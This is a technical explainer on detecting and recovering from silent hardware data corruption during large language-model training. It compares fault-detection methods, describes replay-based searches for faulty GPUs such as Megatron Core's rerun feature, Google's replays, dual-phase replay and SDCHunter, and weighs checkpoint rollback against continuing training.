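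Xia and colleagues ran TrainSDC and several other methods on the same faults in the same two models. The table shows how much each method slowed training and how much higher the final loss was than in a fault-free run. In each pair of loss increases, the first is for faults with ten wrong values and the second is for faults with 100,000.

| Method | Llama: slowdown | Llama: extra loss | Qwen: slowdown | Qwen: extra loss |
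|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0.017 / diverged | 0% | 0.023 / diverged |
| Loss-spike alarm | about 0% | 0.017 / 0.115 | about 0% | 0.022 / 0.125 |
| Test for NaN and infinity | about 0% | 0.017 / 0.118 | about 0% | 0.023 / 0.127 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.7% | 0.018 / 0.107 | 36.7% | 0.021 / 0.126 |
| Berlin team's update-size test | 12.1% | 0.011 / 0.005 | 11.2% | 0.014 / 0.004 |
| LLMFT | 13.5% | 0.017 / 0.094 | 5.6% | 0.022 / 0.105 |
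| TrainSDC | 1.7% | 0.000 / 0.001 | 6.8% | 0.000 / 0.001 |

TrainSDC had the lowest extra loss in every test. On Llama, it also had the smallest slowdown among the more elaborate methods. On Qwen, LLMFT was slightly faster but prevented little of the damage.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table. The team ran the rival methods in its own set-ups, and some results differ sharply from those in the original papers. The Berlin team measured a slowdown of 0.5% to 1% for their test, compared with 11% to 12% here. Xia and colleagues measured the slowdown on fault-free steps, so the gap cannot come from repeating steps after real faults. It probably comes from the implementation. ATTNChecker's 36.7% slowdown on Qwen is also far above the 7% average that Liang and colleagues report.

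The choice of faults also favoured TrainSDC. When each fault changed ten values, faults in the backward pass caused nearly all the damage. TrainSDC's loss scaling targets these faults, while ATTNChecker protects only the forward calculation of attention, and only against extreme values. ATTNChecker could therefore have corrected every fault it was designed for and still had little effect on the final loss.

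All the runs used six GPUs and lasted 814 steps, with a fault in nearly every step. The faults were transient, and the team switched them off whenever a program repeated a step, so the second attempt always succeeded. A defective GPU could fail again on the second attempt, or produce the same wrong query twice and pass the fingerprint test. The comparison left out AEGIS and SpareTrain. AEGIS is the only one of these systems with published results from production training on thousands of GPUs, and no study has tested it against TrainSDC on the same faults.

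## Replaying suspect steps to find the faulty chip

A failed checksum or fingerprint points to the GPU that made the error. A loss spike or NaN does not show which GPU was at fault, and its cause may not be hardware at all. Engineers can learn more by replaying the step, or running it again from the same saved state. In deterministic training, a different result on replay proves that one of the two runs went wrong.

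### What each pattern of agreement suggests

In the basic test, engineers replay the suspect calculation on the GPU that produced the suspicious result, then on another GPU of the same type, and compare all three results.

| Replay on the same GPU | Replay on another GPU | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | Same as the original | Software, data or numerical problem, or damage from an earlier step |
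| Same as the original | Different | Defective GPU that fails every time on this input |
| Different | Same as the first replay | Transient fault, or a defective GPU that fails only sometimes |
| Different | Same as the original | The original was correct and the first replay went wrong, so the GPU is probably defective |
| Different | Different from both | No verdict, because training is not deterministic or several things are wrong |

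When all three results agree, the cause may still be hardware. If a fault damaged the weights ten steps earlier, every GPU that starts from those weights will compute the same bad loss. Before looking for a software bug, engineers should replay training from an older checkpoint.

If a GPU and its replacement compute different results for the same step, and each gets its same result again on a rerun, the replacement could be the defective one. That is unlikely if the original result was NaN and the replacement's is an ordinary number. If both results look ordinary, the step has to be run on a third GPU to tell which one is defective.

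An error that disappears on the first replay is the most misleading pattern. A GPU that fails in one run out of 100 will pass a single replay 99% of the time, so passing one does not show that it is healthy. The mismatch between the two runs is itself evidence that the GPU is faulty, since a healthy one would have produced the same result both times. Because most confirmed faults recur, it is safer to treat such a GPU as defective until long tests suggest otherwise.

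### Megatron Core's rerun feature

NVIDIA has built a version of this test into Megatron Core, the library on which its Megatron-LM framework runs. NVIDIA's *core.rerun_state_machine*, a page of reference documentation, sets out the procedure:

1. The training program tests a result, usually the loss. It can reject a NaN, or a value more than, say, ten times the largest one seen so far.
2. If any worker rejects its result, the program restores the random-number generators, rewinds the data and repeats the forward and backward passes on the same GPUs. This happens before the optimizer runs, so the old weights are still in place. If the result changes, the program reports a transient error.
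3. If the result is the same, the program saves a checkpoint and stops with an exit code that asks for a restart on different hardware. If the result now changes, the program reports a persistent error.
4. If the result is still the same, the program reports a correct result and logs a possible application error.

The restarted job may run on the same GPU by chance, and the program has a separate state for that case. The program can also log rejected results, and a team can use that log to list and skip the steps where a NaN or infinity occurred more than once on the same worker.

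A team can allow the rerun's values to differ slightly from the original ones, but the program must make the same series of checks each time. NVIDIA's example accepts a difference of 0.1%. This tolerance makes the feature usable without deterministic kernels, and it matters little when the rejected value is NaN or ten times too large.

The label "transient error" means only that the same GPU gave a different result the second time, so a GPU that fails once in 50 runs will almost always receive it. NVIDIA's *Resiliency*, a guide to the same feature, advises teams to confirm any flagged machine with standard diagnostics, but those diagnostics miss many of these GPUs.

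The label "correct result" can be wrong too. The program can rerun only the current step, so, as NVIDIA acknowledges, it will not catch a spike caused by an error in an earlier step. The label can also be wrong when the model is split over many GPUs, because the GPU that computes the loss may have received a wrong activation from another GPU in its replica. If that other GPU makes the same error every time and keeps its place after the restart, the bad loss will return and the program may label it correct.

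The rerun feature is off by default, and NVIDIA still labels it experimental. A later version of NVIDIA's *Resiliency* recommends the NaN check but advises against relying on the full rerun procedure yet.

### Google's immediate replays

In a large run, a suspicious number usually depends on hundreds of chips, so a replay has to identify the faulty chip as well as confirm the error. Google was using deterministic replay for this by 2023, when it trained the first Gemini models. It also scanned idle machines for silent corruption and kept spare chips in each SuperPod. According to Google's 2023 report, the fully deterministic set-up let the team find the causes of failures quickly while preparing to train Gemini Ultra, the largest model.

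Finding a faulty machine could still take many hours. Google had to stop training during the search, then go back and repeat many steps that might have been corrupted. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the training program for Google's next generations of models immediately repeats any step whose metrics look suspicious and compares checksums of each device's intermediate results.

Suppose four chips hold successive layers of a model, and each chip computes a checksum of its output:

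| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 5A | 91 | 3C | E0 |
| Replay | 5A | 7D | B2 | 16 |

The results of the two runs differ on chips 2, 3 and 4, but the inputs to chips 3 and 4 also differed. Chip 2 received the same input both times and gave two different outputs, so it is the faulty one.

Google replayed about 0.25% of the steps in this run, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. At these rates, a million-step run would have 2,500 replays, of which 150 would reveal corruption and the other 2,350 would be unnecessary.

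A false alarm delays training by only about one step, so Google can set its thresholds low enough to catch weaker signs of corruption. Replays add roughly 0.25% to the training time in total. When a chip begins to make intermittent errors, Google identifies it within a few minutes and removes it from the job soon afterwards.

One corrupted step in 6,700 looks high next to Google's earlier estimate of one event every week or two. If each step took ten seconds, that rate would mean a corrupted step about every 19 hours. Google has published neither the step time nor the total number of chips, so the two figures are hard to compare. The later run probably used more chips, and the automatic checks may have caught errors that went unnoticed before. A single defective chip may also have corrupted several steps before Google removed it.

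The true rate of corruption was probably even higher, because the program replays only steps whose metrics look unusual. If the replay runs on the same chips, then like AEGIS it also misses any chip that always makes the same mistake.

The method depends partly on Google's Pathways system, in which one Python program directs every chip. That program can monitor the metrics, start a replay and collect the checksums, which Google found relatively simple to build. Most GPU training programs run as thousands of separate processes, which makes the same coordination harder.

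### Splitting the machines two ways

Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance method, dual-phase replay, that locates a faulty machine without device checksums or any other comparison of intermediate values. It divides the machines into groups and runs the training job separately on each group to see where the failure recurs. It then divides the machines differently and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times.

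For example, a cluster of 1,250 machines with eight GPUs each, numbered from 0 to 1,249, can be pictured as a grid of 25 rows of 50. The first phase groups the machines by half-row and the second groups them by column, so each phase has 50 groups of 25 machines.

Suppose machine 812 is faulty. The first phase fails in group 32, which contains machines 800 to 824. The second phase fails in column 12, which contains machines 12, 62, 112 and so on up to 1,212. Only machine 812 is in both, so two rounds of replay are enough to identify it among 1,250 machines. Repeatedly halving the cluster would take up to 11 rounds.

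The general rule divides *z* machines into *n* groups of *m*, where *n* = *z*/*m*. Machine *x* belongs to group ⌊*x*/*m*⌋ (*x*/*m* rounded down) in the first phase and to group *x* mod *n* (the remainder when *x* is divided by *n*) in the second. Two machines in the same first-phase group have numbers less than *m* apart, while two in the same second-phase group have numbers at least *n* apart. If *m* is no larger than *n*, no two machines can share both groups, so only one suspect remains. With groups of 50 machines instead, each phase would have only 25 groups and two suspects would remain.

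The group size also has to be a multiple of the number of machines in a pipeline. Wan and colleagues keep the original run's tensor and pipeline parallelism and change only the number of replicas, because a different split would change the calculations and the communication between GPUs. However, they remove some layers to make the model smaller.

The method assumes one faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues found was the usual case. If machines 357 and 812 were both faulty, two groups would fail in each phase, and four machines (357, 362, 807 and 812) would fit the results. Engineers could then test those four.

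Intermittent faults are harder to locate because the error has to recur in both phases. If a fault appears on average once an hour, a three-hour replay has a 95% chance of showing it, and the chance of seeing it in both phases is about 90%. The search would then occupy all 10,000 GPUs for six hours, or for six days at the same confidence if the fault appears once a day. If the fault appears in the first phase but not the second, the team could remove all 25 machines in the failing group, 2% of the cluster, and search among them later.

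Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, estimate how much computing this kind of search requires. If a fault visibly affects the loss in one step out of 100, finding the faulty GPU takes about 2.9% of the computing for a full training run. At one step in 1,000 it takes 29%, and at one in 10,000 it takes 290%.

ByteDance therefore uses dual-phase replay last. Its system first runs the usual hardware and network tests, then restarts the job in case the problem was temporary, then undoes recent changes to the training code. It starts the replay only if training still fails. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, only 1.23% of failures reached the replay step. Failures that showed up as NaN took 71 minutes to resolve on average and two hours at most, while the other kinds in the comparison averaged under two minutes.

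This order is sensible for common failures, but it can miss a rare hardware fault. If training continues after the restart, the system classifies the failure as temporary. If it continues after the code change is undone, the system attributes the failure to the code. A defective GPU that happens to work correctly for a few hours would lead to the same conclusions and stay in the job.

### SDCHunter: comparing two halves of the cluster

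After an alarm, SDCHunter, the replay system that Zheng and colleagues built, splits the cluster into two halves, runs both from the same checkpoint on the same data and compares their intermediate results. It checks for any difference in the bits rather than waiting for the original failure to recur, because a defective GPU usually produces wrong bits much more often than it visibly changes the loss.

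Zheng and colleagues use the name data-parallel group for a set of GPUs that holds one replica. Suppose a cluster has eight such groups, each split into four pipeline stages that hold successive layers. Groups 1 to 4 form the first half and groups 5 to 8 the second. Groups 1 and 5 receive the same text, as do groups 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8. At each boundary between stages, the program computes a fingerprint of the tensors that one stage sends to the next. In the first step where anything differs, the comparison of activations might look like this:

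| Groups compared | Stage 1 to 2 | Stage 2 to 3 | Stage 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Match | Match | Match |
| 2 and 6 | Match | Match | Match |
| 3 and 7 | Match | Match | Differ |
| 4 and 8 | Match | Match | Match |

Stage 3 received the same input in groups 3 and 7 but sent different outputs, so the faulty GPU is in stage 3 of one of these two groups. If each half averages its own gradients, the error reaches the weights of all four groups in that half at the end of the step. From the next step on, every pair will differ, and the table will no longer show where the error began.

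To find out which group is wrong, SDCHunter runs the same text on a third group of spare, healthy machines. If the spare group's fingerprint matches group 3's, the fault is in group 7. SDCHunter then removes group 7's machines from the job, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint without waiting to identify the faulty GPU.

In ByteDance's deployment, the first phase replayed fewer than 100 steps, and comparing the fingerprints took seconds. Most of the remaining delay came from loading the checkpoint and restarting the job, which any failure requires. Training resumed within an hour.

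Removing a whole group takes away only a small share of the GPUs if a run has many groups. In a run with 128 replicas, one group is less than 1% of the GPUs, but in the example it is an eighth. The fingerprints narrow the search to one pipeline stage, so a team with few replicas could replace only the machines in that stage if it has spares. SDCHunter cannot narrow the search further by comparing the workers that hold different experts, because the kernels that handle experts combine calculation and communication and do not expose their intermediate results.

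The second phase runs offline. The suspect group and a healthy one replay the failing step, and SDCHunter fingerprints every intermediate tensor in both. For example, if group 7's stage 3 holds layers 13 to 18, the fingerprints might all match until the feed-forward part of layer 15, where one GPU's matrix product differs. All later tensors differ too, so the suspect is the GPU that computed the first mismatched tensor.

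To confirm the fault, engineers run the vendor's hardware tools on the suspect chip. If it passes, they replay the recorded calculations repeatedly until the error returns, narrowing them down to one kernel that reproduces it. The same approach works for the occasional CPU that returns wrong results. It has also helped ByteDance find slow machines and machines that left jobs idle.

SDCHunter always replays the original model with the original kernels. Zheng and colleagues considered a small diagnostic model, which would have interfered less with the production job, but rejected it because many defective GPUs fail only on particular kernels and values. Dual-phase replay matches the original workload less closely because it uses fewer layers. SDCHunter's replay can also differ from the original run, since a group may process different text than it did when the alarm went off. A fault that depends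 on a few rare values may therefore take many steps to return, or may not return at all.

### What SDCHunter found

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs in production. It is now the first hardware check ByteDance runs after a loss spike or an unexplained crash, and it shortened the offline search for the faulty GPU from several days to less than an hour.

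In the fault-injection tests, SDCHunter caught 91% of faults, on average three steps after they occurred. Part of that delay may be because it compares values at pipeline boundaries. An error in a weight's gradient does not cross a boundary in the step where it happens, so it shows up only after the optimizer has changed the weights. Some of the 9% that SDCHunter missed may have been errors so small that rounding removed them before they reached a boundary.

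Zheng and colleagues do not report how many alarms did not lead to a faulty GPU, so the count of 40 does not give a success rate. There could be many such alarms, because a replay can miss intermittent errors. If a GPU makes a detectable error in 1% of steps, a 100-step replay has a 63% chance of reproducing one. At 0.1% the chance falls to about 10%, and at 0.01% to 1%.

The rarest confirmed fault appeared in one replay in 100 million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it within an hour, engineers would have to run the calculation about every 12 microseconds. The rarest faults therefore probably took longer than the reported hour to confirm, unless the engineers had already isolated one very short kernel or were lucky.

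### Why not check every kernel?

Fingerprinting every tensor from the start would identify the GPU, the kernel and the wrong tensor in a single replay. Zheng and colleagues measured what this would cost:

| Where the program compares results | Added time | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between workers | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and some of the kernels |
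| After each kernel | 683.9% | The GPU, the kernel and the tensor |

With a check after every kernel, a replay that would normally take an hour takes nearly eight. This slowdown is a particular problem for intermittent faults, because engineers have to wait for the fault to recur. A fault that normally takes five hours to appear would take more than a day and a half.

Most of the extra time in such detailed comparisons is spent moving data. GPU memory is nearly full during training, so the program has to copy tensors to CPU memory. It often has to pause for the copy because the next kernel might overwrite the values. OpGuard avoids most of this copying by computing its fingerprints on the GPU.

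SDCHunter's first phase adds much less overhead because it fingerprints only the tensors that cross pipeline boundaries. In tests on models with 50 billion and 150 billion weights, it increased running time by 3.8% to 3.9% on 128 GPUs and by 1.1% to 2.3% on 512. The system runs only after an alarm, and even the highest overhead adds about four steps' worth of time to a 100-step replay. Zheng and colleagues would like to run it continuously. They suggest computing the fingerprints inside the kernels that send and receive data, which already read every value, but they have not built this.

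### How detailed checks can hide the fault

Detailed checks can also stop the fault from appearing. Zheng and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication on two defective GPUs, with and without detailed recording of intermediate values. Both GPUs made fewer errors with recording on. The extra work probably changed the timing enough to prevent some errors, as frequent comparisons did in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

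The recording also introduced problems, including NaN values that had not occurred in the original run. An engineer who saw only the recorded run could miss the real fault and investigate one the tool had caused.

A clean replay is therefore weaker evidence of a healthy chip if the program was recording every kernel. It makes sense to start with light checks that keep the GPU nearly as busy as in normal training, and to use detailed ones only on a small group of suspects. If the detailed replay finds nothing, engineers can repeat it while recording fewer tensors at a time, to bring the timing closer to normal.

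### When the two halves cannot settle it

SDCHunter assumes that at least one copy of each calculation is correct. It can still find two defective GPUs if they are in different pairs, because it compares each pair separately. For example, if groups 2 and 7 both had a fault, the results would differ between groups 2 and 6 and between groups 3 and 7, and the spare group could be used to identify the faulty group in each pair.

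Two faults in the same pair are harder to locate. If groups 3 and 7 give different wrong answers, the spare group will match neither, so there is no majority. If the spare machines are known to be healthy, groups 3 and 7 are both suspect. Otherwise, the team has to test all three groups against machines it trusts.

If two faulty groups gave exactly the same wrong answer, their fingerprints would match and the comparison would not reveal the fault. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely for hardware because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. If it does happen, they fall back on known good machines and vendor diagnostics. But a software bug would normally produce the same wrong answer in both groups, so if the loss spike returns and every fingerprint matches, engineers should check the code and the data.

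If the spike does not return and every fingerprint matches, the replay is inconclusive. The fault may be too rare to appear in a short replay, or the values that trigger it may not have come up. If the team keeps the original checkpoint and data, it can run a longer replay on part of the cluster. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the exact workload that triggered the alarm for this purpose.

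Salpekar and colleagues describe two other ways to narrow the search at Meta, where interruptions from NaN values and silent corruption often required manual investigation. In one case the team worked backwards from the damaged part of the model to the server that had held it. This works only if the damage has not yet spread through the gradients to weights on other servers. Meta also built a tool that runs deterministic training on single servers and compares their results. The comparison can find a server that corrupts data only occasionally. Because each server runs alone, the test can use any free machine, but it cannot reproduce a fault that depends on the traffic or timing of the full job.

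## Removing the faulty chip and returning to a clean model

Once a check or a replay has identified a faulty GPU, the team has to take it out of the job and choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, to continue from. The newest checkpoint, which is the best choice after an ordinary crash, may contain wrong numbers after silent corruption.

### How far to go back

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, and an alarm goes off at step 11,550. The right checkpoint to restore depends on when the fault began, which the alarm does not show.

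| Steps from fault to alarm | Fault began at step | Newest clean checkpoint | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11,530 | 11,500 | 50 |
| 100 | 11,450 | 11,000 | 550 |
| 1,200 | 10,350 | 10,000 | 1,550 |
| 5,000 | 6,550 | 6,500 | 5,050 |

If the team detects the error at step 11,550, 1,200 steps after it occurred, the checkpoints from steps 10,500, 11,000 and 11,500 all contain it, and the team has to return to step 10,000. At ten seconds per step on 10,000 GPUs, repeating the 1,550 steps takes 4.3 hours, or 43,000 GPU-hours.

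Saving checkpoints more often helps little when corruption is detected late. If detection takes 1,200 steps, the team repeats 1,450 steps on average when it saves every 500 steps, and 1,250 when it saves every 100. If detection took three steps, the average for SDCHunter in fault-injection tests, the team would repeat only about 250 steps while still saving every 500.

Systems that save checkpoints very frequently are designed to recover from crashes. Wan and colleagues save one at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, by alternating between two buffers in CPU memory and keeping backups on other machines. If an error went undetected for 1,200 steps, all these copies would contain it, so a team also needs older checkpoints. For a model the size of Poolside's Laguna M.1, the float32 weights and optimizer state take about 2.7 terabytes. Keeping one checkpoint per 500 steps for the last 5,000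 steps, and one per 5,000 steps before that, would take roughly 80 terabytes by the end of a 100,000-step run.

### Working out when the fault began

A check that catches a wrong calculation shows when that error happened, but the GPU may have made earlier ones. When AEGIS confirms a fault, Lei and colleagues return to the previous checkpoint, which is safe only if it was saved before the GPU's first error. If AEGIS sampled 10% of the matrix multiplications, a GPU would make nine detectable errors on average before the one AEGIS caught. Repeat incidents on the same GPU were seconds to days apart, so the first error could have happened days before AEGIS caught one.

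Engineers can use other records to narrow down when the corruption began. A GPU cannot have damaged the model before it joined the job. A very large wrong gradient also affects Adam's running average *v* for thousands of steps, so engineers can look for the first checkpoint where *v* has an extreme value, though this method does not find small errors.

In deterministic training, the team can replay the run from a trusted checkpoint on healthy GPUs and compare the weights at each later checkpoint to determine whether the originals were corrupted. The original run was clean for as long as every bit matches. Replaying only the latest stretch can miss an earlier error. If the only error happened at step 10,350, a replay from step 11,000 to 11,500 would match the saved weights exactly, because both runs would start from the same wrong weights. As soon as the two runs differ, training can continue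 from the replayed model.

### Comparing the remedies

Reloading an old checkpoint is the slowest remedy. Faster ones work only if the alarm comes early enough.

| Remedy | Delay it tolerates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the gradients and recompute them | None: the alarm must come before the weight update | The step's input data |
| Redo the last step | One step | The weights and optimizer state from before that step |
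| Copy a healthy replica | About one step, and only for errors after the all-reduce | A correct copy of the weights and optimizer state |
| Reload a verified checkpoint | Any, while a clean checkpoint exists | Older checkpoints and time to repeat the work |

TrainSDC uses the first remedy. In its tests, it processed eight groups of text again after each alarm. Xia and colleagues compared the models with fault-free ones on text held out from training. After 813 steps with ten wrong values in each, the models protected by TrainSDC chose the same next token as the fault-free ones 99.1% of the time. Unprotected models did so 94.2% of the time for Llama and 93.1% for Qwen.

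The Berlin team's update-size test responds to a fault by recomputing the step. The optimizer has already calculated new values of *m* and *v* by the time the program can measure an update, so recomputing requires the old values, which a checkpoint of the previous step in CPU memory would supply. The team warns that repeated recomputation could take too much compute if faults are frequent, forcing engineers to replace the chip.

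Re-synchronising the replicas cannot repair an error that entered the shared gradient average. For these errors, the Berlin team mentions the partial repair of resetting Adam's running averages for weights whose gradients spike. Other researchers proposed this method for ordinary training instability, and nobody yet knows whether it would help with corruption, which can affect very many weights at once.

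### What late detection costs

Zheng and colleagues estimated the computing lost to one defective GPU as a share of the total for a full training run. The first column shows how often the fault visibly changes the loss.

| Visible occurrence rate | Expected steps until it shows | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining cost | Debugging cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
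| 10% | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | at least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | at least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

The figures come from a service in which engineers were on call around the clock, and Zheng and colleagues call the retraining estimates optimistic. The last estimate, 1.51%, looks far too low. In the first three rows, each extra step of delay adds 0.001%, which implies a run of about 100,000 steps, so 10,000 repeated steps would be about 10% of the run.

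The estimate of debugging compute assumes that engineers find the faulty machine with dual-phase replay, ByteDance's two-round search. Each replay has to run until the fault appears, so debugging takes 0.029% of the training run's compute divided by the occurrence rate. In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.029% is 29 steps on the whole cluster. At an occurrence rate of 0.01%, debugging takes 290,000 steps, or 2.9 full runs.

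The estimate may be too high. Two rounds of replay, each with a 95% chance of showing the fault, would need only about 6/r steps, where r is the fault rate. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even with the lower estimate, finding a fault with a rate of 0.01% would take 60% of a training run.

### Removing suspects before diagnosing them

Stopping the whole cluster while engineers search for one faulty GPU leaves thousands of healthy GPUs idle. Wan and colleagues therefore remove a group of suspect machines, restart the job, and look for the cause afterwards. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, the group has about eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty.

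Removing the healthy machines wastes little compute. If seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each wait three days for tests, they lose about 4,000 GPU-hours, which the full job uses in 25 minutes. In one case at ByteDance, a job hung and the system removed six machines. Training resumed on replacements long before stress tests, which took several days, showed that two of the six had defective computing cores.

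Replacing a whole group of machines takes more spares than replacing one machine. Wan and colleagues size their standby pool for independent failures of single machines, which gives four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. In their configuration for a model with 256 billion weights, one replica fills eight machines, so replacing it would take four more machines than the pool holds. The job would have to wait while those four were set up, or run with one replica fewer, as Zheng and colleagues do when they resume on the remaining machines.

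Before releasing the suspect machines, engineers should save the inputs and checkpoint that triggered the alarm. The scheduler also has to block the machines, or it may assign them to the job again after the restart.

A deterministic restart with the same number of replicas also tests the diagnosis. The new run's weights should differ from the old run's at some point before the alarm. If they match throughout, the suspect GPU did not damage the model between the restart point and the alarm, and engineers should look for an earlier error or a software cause.

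### When a GPU may return to service

A faulty GPU can pass its tests after a reboot, so a clean result is not enough to show that the GPU is sound. In the reboot experiment by Lei and colleagues, the GPU passed every offline test straight after the reboot, but a month later AEGIS detected it corrupting data again. The experiment covered only one GPU, so it does not show how often reboots hide a defect.

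The cloud provider that supplied the machines for Ma and colleagues tests every machine when a customer returns it, even if the customer reported no problem. The tests stress the communication and computing units and run a small training job with known results. Some of the 15 faulty machines passed these tests at first and failed them only after use in training.

Passing a single training test is also weak evidence that a machine is healthy. Three of the 15 machines made no errors when Ma and colleagues compared every part of a 16-layer model, but all three computed wrong gradients when the team trained a 32-layer model and checked only once per step.

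The evidence a team should demand depends on why it removed the GPU:

| Situation | Evidence before return |
|---|---|
| Engineers confirmed another GPU in the group as the cause | Standard entry tests, and an exact match with a healthy GPU on the step that raised the alarm |
| Engineers suspect the GPU but cannot reproduce the error | Many replays of the original workload under full load, then a trial period in a job that checks its results |
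| Engineers confirmed the fault | Repair or replacement, then the tests for new hardware |

By the rule for repeated tests, the number of clean replays needed to clear an unconfirmed suspect is about three divided by the error's occurrence rate. If the error never reappeared, no number of replays can firmly clear the GPU, and leaving it out usually wastes less compute. One idle GPU wastes 0.01% of a run on 10,000 GPUs, while a rollback of 1,550 steps wastes 1.55% of a 100,000-step run. Returning the GPU is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it causes another such rollback is below about 0.6%.

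### Whether every corruption calls for a rollback

A GPU with a confirmed fault should always be removed, but the work done since the fault began can sometimes be kept. The Berlin team corrupted a 60-million-weight model at step 500 and measured the loss at step 1,000. A fault that lasted one step left the loss at 4.30, the same as without a fault, while one that lasted nine steps raised it to 4.35. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, faults in up to 0.5% of steps left the final weights close to those of a fault-free run.

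However, the weights never returned to the fault-free path in any of Tyagi and colleagues' runs, and with faults in 1% of steps or more they kept moving away from it. Lasting harm can also go unnoticed when perplexity or loss looks normal, as with the lower scores on language tests and the errors in queries and keys. Once a team accepts a damaged checkpoint, a replay from an earlier one will no longer match the run, so the team can't use that replay to verify later work.

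The Berlin team's estimate of 30 to 40 lost steps per fault can be used to roughly compare continuing with rolling back. Suppose a GPU was faulty for 1,200 steps and a rollback would repeat 1,550. If the GPU corrupted 1% of the 1,200 steps, the 12 errors would lose at most about 480 steps of progress, so continuing is better by this measure. If it corrupted 5%, the 60 errors could lose up to 2,400 steps, so the rollback is worthwhile.

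This calculation covers only the loss, and it is based on small models trained on one GPU. Engineers are also usually unsure how many errors occurred, because they know only about the ones they caught. A team should lean towards a rollback if the fault began early in training, when models are most vulnerable, or if the optimizer state contains extreme values. If a check catches a single small error within the step, recomputing that step is better than either choice.
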